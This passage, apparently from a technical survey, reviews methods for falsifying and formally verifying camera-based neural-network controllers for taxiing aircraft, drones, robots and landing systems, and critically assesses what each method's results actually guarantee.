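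There is also a practical reason to search over scenes. Most falsification tools treat the input as a signal they can set freely, such as wind speed. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that this does not work for a camera, because each image depends on where the vehicle already is. They instead search over descriptions of the environment and let the simulator generate the images.

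### Working backwards from the runway edge

Mapping the dangerous starting states with random runs takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to draw a new image at every step of every run. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Kaustav Chakraborty and Somil Bansal avoid most of this computation by computing a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the vehicle enters an unsafe state within a given time.

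In the model, the Cessna's state consists of its cross-track error, its heading error and its distance along the runway. A grid with 101 values for each variable gives about a million points. X-Plane draws one image for each point, and the network and steering rule turn that image into a command. The resulting table of commands replaces the camera and the network for the rest of the calculation.

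Each grid point then starts with a value equal to its distance from the unsafe region, counted as negative off the runway. The calculation works backwards in time, in effect lowering a point's value whenever the aircraft would next move to a state with a lower one. The final value is the smallest distance on the whole run from that point, which is the robustness of the requirement to stay on the runway. The points with negative values form the tube.

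The analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days. The result is not a proof, because neighbouring grid points are 22 centimetres, about half a degree and 1.5 metres apart, and the network could respond in any way to an image taken between them.

They repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of position and heading. Even then, an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards leaves the runway. Failures that occur only with the camera-based estimates must come from vision. There were more of these to the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from that side.

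One cluster of failures occurred in the morning, for starts about 110 metres along the runway. The network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it and off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally at night, when the strip was too dark to make out, but brightening only the strip in the night image made the position estimate worse again. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness did cause failures because the centreline was hard to see.

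A random search needed 145 runs on average to hit the painted-strip failure once. At six seconds a run, that takes only about 15 minutes, but someone still has to recognise it as a distinct kind of failure. On the map of the state space, the failure stood out as an unusually large unsafe region.

The same method worked on a wheeled robot that navigates offices, although the robot's state has five numbers and the calculation took 6.5 days. The robot drove at gaps too narrow for it. It also hit one wall, but stopped hitting it when the researchers changed the wall's colour in the image.

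### Large errors that do no harm

Grids become unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) therefore train a neural network to approximate the values, and add the time of day and cloud cover as inputs. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 for a grid.

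Neither cloud nor the aircraft's shadow made a significant difference here, although the shadow had caused Boeing's network a lot of trouble. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the result for cloud to the averaging of the image before it enters the network. The same step may explain the result for the shadow. If only the brightest pixels in each square count, as with the small network, a shadow disappears unless it covers nearly the whole square.

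They also tested whether the network's error on an image predicts a failure of the aircraft, and found that it is a poor predictor. From some states the estimate was far off but the aircraft recovered, and from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold for a "large" error did not solve this. Training five networks and treating disagreement as a warning did not solve it either, because in some dangerous states all five agreed on a wrong answer. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) similarly found that the effect of a camera disturbance on a driving model is only a limited guide to what happens in closed loop.

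The unsafe set can be used to label training images for a warning system. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a classifier on 240,000 images from three runways in the morning and at night, each labelled by whether the aircraft would later fail. They tested it on five runways in the evening, two of which were not in the training data. When tuned to be cautious, it detected 99.2 per cent of the dangerous images on average. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, only about 70 per cent of its classifications were correct, and nearly all the errors were false alarms.

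When each warning also slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second, the unsafe share of the state space fell from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. This drop may somewhat overstate the benefit. At the combined system's rate of 25 images a second, the aircraft needs 20 seconds of continuous warnings to stop, but the values cover only 10 seconds. If the team kept that limit for the slowed aircraft, some of the runs counted as saved may still fail after the 10 seconds.

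Retraining the network on images from the unsafe set shrank that set by 20 per cent. As with Boeing's network, the gain was uneven. On a runway at Atlanta that had supplied none of the added images, the retrained network did better from some starting states and worse from others. One of its failures occurred where another runway merged from the side.

### Choosing the next run

Recent falsification research aims to find failures in fewer simulations. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to choose the next run. The prompt contains the names of the inputs, the robustness of earlier runs and when each run came closest to failing. On 14 of 21 requirements from a standard competition, this method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, and on six it usually found a failure on the first attempt.

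Meaningful names probably help a great deal. For example, one requirement is that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, and anyone who knows what a throttle is would try to violate it by first opening the throttle fully. None of these benchmarks involves a camera, but the approach might well suit a search like the one on TaxiNet, because "time of day" and "cloud type" are also meaningful names.

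Elimelech and colleagues instead save computation by making a small change to the environment and recalculating only the affected part of the run. This is useful when rendering images takes up much of the computing time. They tested their program on a simulated car that avoids obstacles.

Other researchers search over scenes and image quality together. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) varies both the road and the image disturbance, and can also strengthen a disturbance step by step until the car fails. The effect of a disturbance depends heavily on the system under test. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), Gaussian noise cut the success rate from 100 to 86 per cent in one driving simulator, but only to 98 per cent in another. Even successful runs in the first simulator had far more jitter, 44.8 per cent compared with 2.8 per cent without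 noise.

A learned model that needs little compute can also replace the simulator during the search, as in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026). Any failure found this way may come from an error in the learned model, so the method ends by repeating the run on the original system. Failures in a simulator may also come from unrealistic images. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system failed all three runs on a simulator's raw images and completed all three when the same scenario was rendered more realistically.

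## Computing the camera images from a three-dimensional scene

A simulator draws each image by applying fixed rules to a stored description of the scene. Those rules provide the formula for the camera that was missing from the loop equation. A simulation applies them to one position at a time, but a proof needs the images from every position in a region. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) showed how to get these images for a drone that follows a road among tree-like obstacles. The paper's tool, AirVerif, tries to prove a reach-avoid property, which is that every flight from a small starting region reaches a target plane without hitting anything.

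### How a triangle becomes pixels

In a pinhole camera, light enters through a small hole and lands on a flat film behind it, upside down. Graphics programmers avoid the inversion by imagining a canvas at the same distance in front of the hole. That distance is the focal length, l. A point x metres to the side of the camera's axis and z metres ahead appears on the canvas at a distance x′ from the centre:

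x′ = l·x / z

With a focal length of 35 millimetres, a tree 1 metre to the side and 10 metres ahead appears 3.5 millimetres to the side of the image's centre. Dividing this distance, x′, by the width of a pixel and rounding down gives the pixel's column. The same calculation with the vertical distance and the height of a pixel gives its row.

The scene itself is a list of triangles with a colour at each corner. Habeeb and colleagues turn it into an image in five steps:

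1. Work out where each corner lies relative to the camera.
2. Discard the triangles outside the field of view, and trim those that cross its border.
3. Project the remaining corners onto the canvas and find the pixel that each one falls in.
4. Draw a new triangle between the top-left points of those pixels, and colour every pixel whose centre lies inside it by blending the corner colours.
5. Where triangles overlap, keep the colour of the nearest one.

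The fourth step makes the proof possible because the new triangle depends only on which pixels the corners fall in, so a corner can shift within its pixel without changing the image. In a real camera, however, each pixel averages the light that falls on it, so its value can change gradually as an edge moves across it.

### How far the camera can move before the image changes

An image-invariant region is a set of camera positions that all produce the same image. The network must give the same command throughout such a region, so running it once gives the command for infinitely many positions. The network can be any size, because the method doesn't require analysing its inner workings.

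The size of a region follows from the projection formula. Suppose a corner has sideways position X and lies a distance z ahead of the camera, whose own sideways position is p. If w is the width of a pixel, the corner stays in column a as long as

a ≤ l(X − p) / (w·z) < a + 1

The values of p that satisfy this cover a range of width w·z/l, where w is the width of a pixel. One of the cameras that Habeeb and colleagues describe has 1,920 pixels across a canvas 25.07 millimetres wide, so w is 0.0131 millimetres. For a corner 10 metres away, with l equal to 0.035 metres, the range is 3.7 millimetres wide. The same calculation for the 1,080 rows gives a vertical range of 4.9 millimetres. Both ranges shrink as the camera gets closer to the corner, so the region for a single corner is a pyramid with its top cut off.

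In a scene with many corners, each must stay in its own pixel, so the invariant region is the overlap of the regions for the individual corners. The number of invariant regions grows quickly as corners are added. For example, suppose a starting square 1 centimetre on each side faces 100 corners, all about 10 metres away. Each corner crosses into a new column about 2.7 times along the square's width and into a new row about twice along its height. If the crossings all happen at different places, roughly 270 vertical lines and 200 horizontal ones divide the square into about 55,000 rectangles. Movement towards the corners divides these rectangles further.

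Because the drone's camera has only 49 by 49 pixels, a corner 10 metres away stays in the same pixel column for 14.6 centimetres of movement and in the same row for 10.9 centimetres. The same calculation then gives about 80 rectangles for a single step, but each region can split again after every later step, so the total grows exponentially with the length of the flight.

### An exact search, region by region

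AirVerif usually starts with a cube of possible positions 1 centimetre on each side. A constraint solver picks a position in the cube, and AirVerif calculates the invariant region around it from inequalities like the one above. The solver then searches for a position that no region covers yet, and the process repeats until the regions cover the whole cube.

For each region, the tool renders one image and runs the network, which chooses between turning left, going straight and turning right. In the model, a turn moves the drone at 30 degrees to its course while the camera keeps pointing ahead. Every position in the region moves by the same amount, so the region keeps its shape. If the volume the region sweeps through touches a triangle, at least one starting position leads to a collision. Otherwise, the tool removes any part that has passed the target plane, divides the rest into new invariant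 regions and repeats the process.

This calculation adds no impossible positions, so any collision it finds is real within the model. If the tool checks every region without finding a collision, every flight is safe.

Habeeb and colleagues assume that every command moves the drone forward by at least some fixed distance, so the search always ends eventually. If that distance is half a metre, a flight to a plane 9.5 metres away takes at most 19 steps. Each region splits into a finite number of pieces, so the total is also finite. They compare this to a game by the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which a player repeatedly replaces a numbered ball in a box with any finite number of lower-numbered balls. The box eventually becomes empty, however many balls the player adds. The argument does not apply to a vehicle that can stop, hover or turn back.

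### Grouping regions and checking collisions

Many different images lead to the same command, so a second version of the search groups all regions with the same command. It encloses each group in the smallest convex shape that contains it and moves that shape as a unit. The gaps between the regions can contain positions where the network would choose a different command. The shape is therefore an over-approximation, and a collision found by the search may be spurious, meaning that no real flight leads to it.

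When a moving shape hits a triangle, the tool checks which of the original regions inside it would hit the triangle on their own. It takes the colliding part of each and traces it backwards by undoing the commands one at a time. At every step it keeps only the positions in a region where the network actually outputs that command. The collision is real if any positions remain at the start; otherwise the tool discards it and continues.

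The scenes ranged from 16 to 286 triangles. The exact search had a limit of 30 minutes, while the grouped search had no limit.

| Scene | Edges | Exact search | Grouped search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 54 s | 2 min 58 s | Safe |
| 3 | 39 | 3 min 42 s | 3 min 15 s | Safe |
| 4 | 66 | Unfinished | 4 min | Safe |
| 7 | 636 | Unfinished | 27 min 38 s | Safe |
| 12 | 313 | Unfinished | 40 min 9 s | Safe |
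| 13 | 42 | 6 s | 32 s | Collision |
| 16 | 78 | 5 min 34 s | 1 min 3 s | Collision |

Habeeb and colleagues describe the exact search as effective up to around 100 triangles, but it proved safety only in scenes 1 and 3. It found a collision in all seven cases where one existed. The grouped search decided all 18 cases, but in the largest scene the proof covers only a quarter of the starting cube, because the solver could not list all the images from the full cube.

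Even a full cube is a very small starting region. A cubic metre contains a million such cubes, and at 54 seconds each they would take about 20 months on one computer.

Invariant regions also help with falsification. A third version of the search starts with the regions whose commands point most directly at nearby obstacles. In seven cases with few collisions, it found 1 to 12 collisions in each within 30 minutes, while simulated flights from sampled points found none. The simulations did better in two scenes where collisions were common, finding the first collision within a second.

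### A range of colours for every pixel

Listing every image is wasteful when most of them lead to the same command. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a single interval image, which gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit for red, green and blue. The interval image must contain every image that the camera could capture from the region.

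The tool CamVerif first treats each triangle as if it were alone in the scene. It finds all the images of that triangle that a camera in the region could produce, which are usually few, and records the range of colours and distances at each pixel. It then combines the triangles pixel by pixel. If one triangle is certainly nearer than another at a pixel, the farther one cannot be visible there and the tool ignores it. Otherwise, the tool includes the colours of both.

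Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle in front of a green one on a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle appears in every image at a distance of 10 to 10.5, and the green triangle is never nearer than 20, so the pixel is definitely red. At another pixel, the red triangle appears in only some of the images, so the pixel could be red, green or white. The combined range for that pixel runs from 0 to 255 in each of the red, green and blue channels, so it includes all 16.8 million possible colours, although only three can occur.

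The method is sound because it excludes a triangle only when another one is nearer from every position in the region. The camera sees the nearest triangle, so the tool can never exclude that one. The guarantee holds only if each triangle has one flat colour, because the published formula uses the colour of a single corner for the whole triangle.

CamVerif then runs α,β-CROWN on the interval image to check, for each of the three commands, whether any image within the limits can produce it. If two commands are possible, the search branches and moves the whole region according to each one.

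When a branch hits an obstacle, the tool traces the colliding part back to the last point where the search branched. It computes a new interval image for that smaller part alone, which gives tighter limits. If the verifier now rules out the command that led to the collision, the collision was spurious. If that is the only command left, the tool traces the part back to the previous branching point. If several commands are still possible, it divides the part into smaller cubes and tries again. After a set number of rounds, it switches to invariant regions, so in principle it always reaches a definite answer.

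### From hundreds of edges to tens of thousands

Habeeb and colleagues ran both tools on the road-following drone and on a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. The robot has its own network, but its camera and motion are similar to the drone's. CamVerif decided 28 cases, while AirVerif finished only 15 of them, none with more than 636 edges.

| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | AirVerif | CamVerif |
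|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scene 2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3 h 9 min |
| Road scene 5 | 186 | 10.5 m | 18 min | 9 min |
| Road scene 7 | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 min | 4 h 45 min |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | Did not finish | 48 min |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | Did not finish | 36 h |
| London | 68,400 | 10.5 m | Did not finish | 82 h |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 25.5 m | Did not finish | Undecided after 20 h |

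All the finished cases in the table are safe. In the scene with buildings, AirVerif took more than nine hours to find only 22 of the invariant regions in the starting cube, while CamVerif computed the cube's interval image in three minutes. On small scenes, though, the interval image is sometimes too loose for efficient verification. In road scene 2, CamVerif had to examine 240 smaller pieces to dismiss three spurious collisions.

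Although the London scene is large, its result does not show that the network steers well. CamVerif computed interval images for 403 regions and could not rule out any of the three commands in any of them. The drone was safe because no sequence of those commands would have made it hit anything within 10.5 metres, so any network that chose among them would have passed. The result for the largest scene, with 95,850 edges, is nearly as weak, since the tool ruled out only 5 of 1,191 possible commands. In the simplest road scene, by contrast, the verifier ruled out all but one command at every step.

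These flights also contain few decisions. In that simple scene, the tool needed only 12 interval images for 10.5 metres, so the modelled drone moves nearly 90 centimetres between images. Both papers give an interval of about 33 milliseconds between images, which would mean a speed of about 95 kilometres an hour. At 5 metres per second, the drone would take about 64 images over the same distance. So many extra steps would probably be a serious obstacle, since all five of the 25.5-metre cases were still undecided after 20 hours.

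### Letting the camera turn

Both tools keep the camera pointing in one direction, so they can't handle the taxiing problem, where heading error is one of the two state variables. Yang and Rinard had already handled a turning camera in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), but in a much simpler scene: a flat, straight road with a centreline and two side lines under a black sky. The camera takes grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the network estimates the camera's sideways offset and its angle to the road.

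The offset can be up to 40 units (one unit is roughly 5 centimetres) and the angle up to 60 degrees, in either direction. Yang and Rinard's method, Tiler, divides these ranges into 960,000 cells, each covering 0.1 units and 0.1 degrees. For each pixel in the lower half of the image, it follows a ray from the camera to the road. As the camera moves within a cell, the point where the ray meets the road sweeps over a small area. The road's brightness depends only on the sideways position, so the leftmost and rightmost points of that area determine the pixel's possible values.

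A solver then finds the largest and smallest estimates the network can produce from those pixel ranges. If the true offset in a cell lies between A and B, and the estimate between C and D, the error cannot exceed the larger of D − A and B − C. The full calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

It proved that the offset estimate is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle estimate never by more than 7.13 degrees. The largest errors found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, which means that much of the worst-case error comes from the network itself, not from loose bounds. In 99 per cent of the state space, the proved limit on the offset error was 2.65 units.

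Smaller cells allow tighter error bounds, because even a perfect network gets a bound as wide as the cell, but halving both sides of the cells quadruples their number. With cells larger than 0.2 units and degrees, the total time rose again because each cell became much harder to solve.

Tiler bounds the error of an estimate but does not follow the vehicle's motion. Its results could still be used in a closed-loop analysis, since a steering rule could turn each cell's range of estimates into a range of steering angles. A dashed centreline would require more computation, because the image would also depend on the vehicle's position along the road. Dividing the length of one dash and gap into 100 parts would increase the computing time from 15 hours to 1,500. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use the simplicity of a scene made of a few painted lines to write the camera itself as a neural network.

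### Scenes learned from photographs

For more realistic scenes, *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces triangles with Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program can learn the blobs from ordinary photographs, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. The renderer projects each blob onto the image, computes its opacity at each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back.

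The blending is difficult to bound because the order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. If several blobs might be in front, a simple method counts each as the front one and adds up too much colour. Li and colleagues avoid sorting the blobs and instead check whether one blob in each pair hides the other. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound for red at one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

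The program handles camera rotation, and in most tests on the same scenes at 49 by 49 pixels it ran about 2 to 14 times faster than interval images. For larger movements, its limits were often looser than those from interval images. In one scene with a pine tree, where the camera could move by 0.02 units in each direction, the average gap between the upper and lower colours was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for interval images, out of a possible 1.73.

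The difficulty is greater in large scenes. For an airport with 878,217 blobs, analysing a rotation of up to 0.001 radians either way took 20 minutes and gave an average gap of 0.40, although sampled images varied by only 0.02. Covering 20 degrees of rotation from one position would take about 175 of these calculations, or 58 hours, and the limits might still be too loose for a verifier to exclude any command.

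Those experiments only compute bounds on the images. A second paper of the same name, by Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), propagates the bounds through networks that classify images or estimate the camera's pose, but it too is limited to the open loop.

### Keeping track of pixels that change together

Giving each pixel a separate range of possible values discards information about how the pixels change together. When an arm swings across a picture, the pixels on one side darken as those on the other side brighten, but separate ranges also allow all of them to be dark at once, as if the arm were in several places. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) keeps this information by giving each pixel two linear formulas, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. The formulas for an object's pixels all depend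 on the same few quantities, such as the angle of the arm.

Estornell and colleagues tested their method on three standard control problems: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, and Acrobot, which consists of two linked arms. Each image is made by layering cut-out objects over a background. In Acrobot, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also shifts with the end of the first. They compute bounds on the pixels of each cut-out separately, then on the layered image. They pass these bounds through the network and the equations of motion to get a box of possible next states, and repeat the calculation from that box.

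The largest pictures had 100 by 100 pixels in colour, or 30,000 numbers, compared with 128 for the small TaxiNet. Computing bounds for one such picture took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The method computed reachable sets several steps ahead, but they widened over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm. The experiments did not include an unsafe region.

Rotating and shifting flat cut-outs suits a fixed camera that watches a mechanism from the side. A camera on a moving vehicle sees new faces of an object as it passes, which a flat cut-out cannot show.

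### What the calculated images leave out

All these methods need a complete model of everything the camera can see. If someone leaves a box beside the road, it appears in the real images but not in the computed ones, and the network may respond to it even if the vehicle would never hit it. Habeeb and colleagues suggest building triangle models of real test tracks with existing methods for reconstructing urban scenes. A warehouse may be the most promising place to start, since its owner controls what is in it. But moving a shelf changes the list of triangles, so the scene would have to be verified again, and CamVerif took between 71 minutes and 36 hours to verify the warehouse scenes over 10.5 metres.

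The experiments also keep the lighting fixed. Each triangle has a constant colour, and Yang and Rinard's road has a constant brightness. These proofs therefore do not cover the dim mornings and moving shadows that caused problems for Boeing's TaxiNet. Estornell and colleagues include brightness and contrast in their general definition of a transformation, but their experiments vary only position and rotation.

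None of the closed-loop experiments includes sensor noise. Invariant regions require noise-free images, because changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a different image. Methods that use ranges could allow for noise by widening every range by a few levels. The verifier would then be less likely to determine a single command, so the search would branch more often.

A proof also applies to only one version of the network, and engineers retrain networks regularly. Habeeb's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2025), develops ways to measure how far a new network's outputs, and the resulting motion, can differ from the old one's. If the difference is small enough, the old safety proof can still apply to the new network. Habeeb tests the idea on a rocket-landing controller.

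## Landing approaches: the runway camera written as a neural network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry reduce the view from a landing aircraft to the two long edges of the runway, modelled as straight lines 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. Their simulated camera produces 16-by-16-pixel images in which a pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise. Computing such an image takes so little arithmetic that they could write the camera as a neural network, with coefficients that come from geometry instead of training. Their tool, NNLander-VeriF, feeds this network's output into the controller, giving the verifier a single network from the aircraft's state to its command.

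### Turning a runway edge into pixels

A ReLU network can compute only continuous piecewise linear functions, so it cannot exactly represent pinhole projection, which divides by distance. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by the image coordinates of a runway line's two ends, (ζ1, ζ2) for the near end and (ζ3, ζ4) for the far end. This moves the division out of the network and into the equations of motion. Each set of image coordinates corresponds to exactly one state of the aircraft, so a property proved in one description also holds in the other.

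The camera network then has to work out which pixels the line passes through. It does this by testing the four edges of each pixel. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel edge from A to B, the network calculates four numbers. The signs of O1 and O2 show on which side of the pixel edge the two ends of the runway line lie, and the signs of O3 and O4 show on which side of the runway line A and B lie. The first of these is

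O1 = ζ1(Ay − By) + ζ2(Bx − Ax) + AxBy − AyBx

Since A and B never move, this is a weighted sum of the inputs, which a network layer can calculate exactly. O3 and O4 also contain ζ1ζ4 − ζ2ζ3, which is not a weighted sum, so the network receives it precomputed as a fifth input.

Suppose the runway line goes from (1, 8) to (9, 10) in the image, and the pixel edge goes from (3, 8) to (3, 9). Then O1 is 2, O2 is −6, O3 is −4 and O4 is 4. O1 and O2 have opposite signs, and so do O3 and O4, so the line crosses the edge.

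The network compares two signs using the expression |a| + |b| − |a + b|, which is zero if a and b have the same sign and positive if their signs differ. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so each comparison takes six. Including the units that combine the results for all four edges, the network needs 68 units per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 per line for a 16 by 16 image. A 640 by 480 image would need about 21 million per line.

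The network's images are not quite the same as the pinhole camera's, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that they are. A pixel in their camera jumps from 0 to 1 when the line reaches it, but the output of a ReLU network can only change gradually. In the example, the two comparisons give 4 and 8, and the second value would shrink towards zero as the line moved towards the end of the pixel edge. The analysis therefore applies to a controller that receives these graded values. The same controller might give different commands if it received only zeros and ones.

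### How far a command may stray

The controller is a small network with two layers of 128 units, trained to imitate example landings. The simulated aircraft flies straight towards the runway at 25 metres per second. The controller's only output, updated ten times a second, is how fast the aircraft pitches up or down. Three image coordinates, each running from 0 to 16, are enough to describe this motion. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the space of these coordinates into 4,096 cells, each one pixel wide.

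The analysis starts by finding out how much the command may vary within a cell before the aircraft becomes unsafe:

1. For each cell, calculate the command at its centre and the state that follows one step later.
2. Add a margin around that state to cover the rest of the cell. One part of the margin allows for the different starting states, and the other for commands that differ from the centre's by up to an assumed amount, μ.
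3. Record every cell that the margin touches as a possible next cell.
4. Use a logic solver to check whether any sequence of 20 such moves leads to the unsafe cell. If none does, increase μ and repeat.
5. With the largest μ that passes, use the verifier PeregriNN to check in each cell that no command differs from the centre's by more than μ.

Verification methods usually compute the possible commands first and then the states those commands lead to. Santa Cruz and Shoukry reverse this order to avoid the loose bounds that verifiers tend to return.

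The paper tests seven values of μ, from 0.1 to 1.1. Building and checking the map of moves took 2,000 seconds for the smallest value and 7,000 seconds for the largest, which still passed the check. PeregriNN then took an average of 76 seconds per cell, and the paper reports that the controller is safe.

### How little the safe verdict covers

Twenty steps of 0.1 seconds each cover two seconds, or 50 metres of flight. The example landing in the same paper takes about 1,000 steps.

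The unsafe set is also very small, covering only the cell around a single state in which the aircraft is 800 metres from the runway, 200 metres up and pitched at 1 radian (57 degrees). An aircraft that starts much more than 50 metres from that point cannot reach it in two seconds, whatever the controller does. The method can in principle handle more useful requirements. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give two examples, that the aircraft eventually reaches the ground with level pitch and that it lands before the end of the runway, but they test neither in their experiment.

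The limit on the command is also loose. A deviation of 1.1 radians per second is 63 degrees per second, far more than a normal landing needs. Any controller whose commands all stay between −0.55 and 0.55 radians per second would pass the check.

For a deviation of 1.1, the published margin formula adds about 2.5 pixels at every step, on a grid only 16 pixels wide. After 20 steps, the possible states should cover the whole grid, so it is unclear how the check could keep them out of the unsafe cell. The unsafe state may lie outside the grid, but that depends on the width of the image sensor, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry do not give.

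The reported timings cover 100 randomly chosen cells and cells 1 to 500, so at most 600 of the 4,096. Checking all 4,096 at 76 seconds each would take about 86 hours. As in the continuous-steering analysis of taxiing, any unchecked cell that a run can enter leaves a gap in the proof.

The lasting contribution is therefore the camera network, which lets an ordinary verifier analyse the camera and controller together. Its main limitations, according to Santa Cruz and Shoukry, are that it cannot represent image noise and that it needs more computation as the number of pixels grows.

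### Guaranteed position estimates

Real images also contain buildings, vehicles and stray bright pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, use the camera network to find the runway among them and to limit the error of the position estimate. They again divide the possible states into cells, and work out in advance which pixels the runway could occupy from each cell. When an image arrives, the program does the following:

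1. For each cell, it blanks out every pixel that the runway could not occupy from there.
2. It checks whether the remaining pixels form a line at an angle and distance that the camera could see from that cell, and selects the cell that matches.
3. It passes the cleaned image to an ordinary trained network, which estimates the aircraft's state.
4. If the estimate lies inside the selected cell, the program keeps it. Otherwise it returns the centre of the cell.

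The final error is at most 4Lδ, however unreliable the trained network is, because the network's output is used only when it falls inside the right cell. Here δ is the size of a cell in image coordinates, and L is the maximum change in the aircraft's state per unit of movement in the image.

The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the image looks like a runway and no other object touches a pixel that the runway could occupy from the correct cell. A parallel runway could violate the first condition, and an aircraft standing on the runway would violate the second.

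Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method indoors on a model runway 30 centimetres long, using an event-based camera, which registers changes in brightness. Preparing each of the 27 cells took about 20 minutes, or nine hours in all. They processed 1,320 images and report the error for two of them, 0.0777 and 0.045. Both errors are within the guarantee, and both combine metres and radians. The cells covered a range of only 0.2 in each of height, distance and pitch, so a program that always output the middle of the range, whatever the camera recorded, would never be wrong by more than 0.17.

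A later version covers the camera's full pose (three position coordinates and three angles). In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) model a complete set of runway markings with 19 polygons. They ran a trained estimator on 5.83 million simulated poses, took the largest error, and added a margin for poses between those simulated.

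For a model runway 30 centimetres long, viewed from 1.2 to 4 metres away, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.03 metres in position and 31.5 degrees in orientation. This guarantee is too weak to be useful, because always answering the middle of the permitted range would give errors of at most about 1.6 metres and 20 degrees. The guarantee for a road sign is more informative, at 0.43 metres and 21.8 degrees, compared with errors of up to 0.8 metres and 45 degrees from always answering the middle of the range.

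In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) compute a set of poses that must contain the true one, without using a trained estimator. Before the flight, their program divides the possible poses into cells and computes the area of the image that the runway markings could cover from each cell. During the approach, it discards the cells that do not fit the camera image, then uses the corners of the markings to narrow down the rest. In tests on 100 random simulated landing poses, the set always contained the true pose.

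With the runway number 30 as the target, the set filled 0.16 per cent of the original six-dimensional volume on average. Narrowing each of the six ranges to only a third of its width would leave about the same share, 0.14 per cent. The calculation took 2.8 seconds per image, during which an aircraft at 25 metres per second flies 70 metres. Ladner and his co-authors used MATLAB and expect a more efficient implementation to shorten the calculation.

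### Losing sight of the runway

None of these estimators was connected to a controller. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) tested a complete loop. A twin-engine Beechcraft Baron 58 flew the last 800 metres of an approach to Ann Arbor airport in the X-Plane simulator. A neural network located the runway roughly, and classical image matching against stored pictures found its corners. The system then calculated the pose from the corners using geometry.

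The requirement had five parts, which applied until the aircraft was 5 metres above the ground:

- The forward speed must stay close to 1.3 times the stall speed, between 2.6 metres per second below and 5.1 above.
- The sideways speed must not exceed 1.5 metres per second.
- The aircraft must not climb, or descend at more than twice the normal rate.
- It must stay within 2 degrees of the runway's centreline, measured from the far end.
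- It must stay close to the normal 3-degree glide path, with a tolerance of 0.7 degrees and some allowance for the touchdown point.

Shoouri and colleagues checked these limits against recordings of an airline flight and a private flight. Both flights broke the limit on forward speed. The researchers suspect noisy measurements, and note that the limits are rough estimates that pilots do not have to follow exactly. So a violation in the simulator does not necessarily mean a dangerous landing.

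They first replaced the camera with perfect measurements and added noise to one measurement at a time, increasing it until the falsification tool Breach found a violation. The table compares the largest noise at which Breach found no violation with the vision system's average error when a barometer supplied the height.

| Quantity | Noise tolerated | Average vision error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.25 m |
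| Distance to runway | 15% | 4.5 m |
| Height | 16% | 0.03 m |
| Roll | 2° | 0.10° |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.07° |
| Yaw | 2.5° | 0.04° |

No violation occurred with the camera back in the loop and the aircraft starting on the glide path. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because Breach had only five attempts at each noise level and never disturbed two quantities at once.

The aircraft did less well when it started away from the glide path. The researchers tried a grid of 441 starts, offset by up to 10 metres sideways and vertically. With perfect measurements, the aircraft coped with sideways offsets from −6 to 7 metres and vertical ones from −9 to 8. With the camera, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 and −7 to 6, reducing the area of acceptable starts by about 40 per cent. Most violations were of the limits on sideways and vertical speed, so the aircraft may often have been correcting its position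 too quickly.

In some runs the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the image, and the vision system stopped giving sensible estimates. The guarantees described above do not cover this failure, because the grid in NNLander-VeriF stops at the image borders and the certified estimators need the target to be clearly visible. A proof for a real landing would also have to show that the controller keeps the runway in view.

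### Which light is safe to land in

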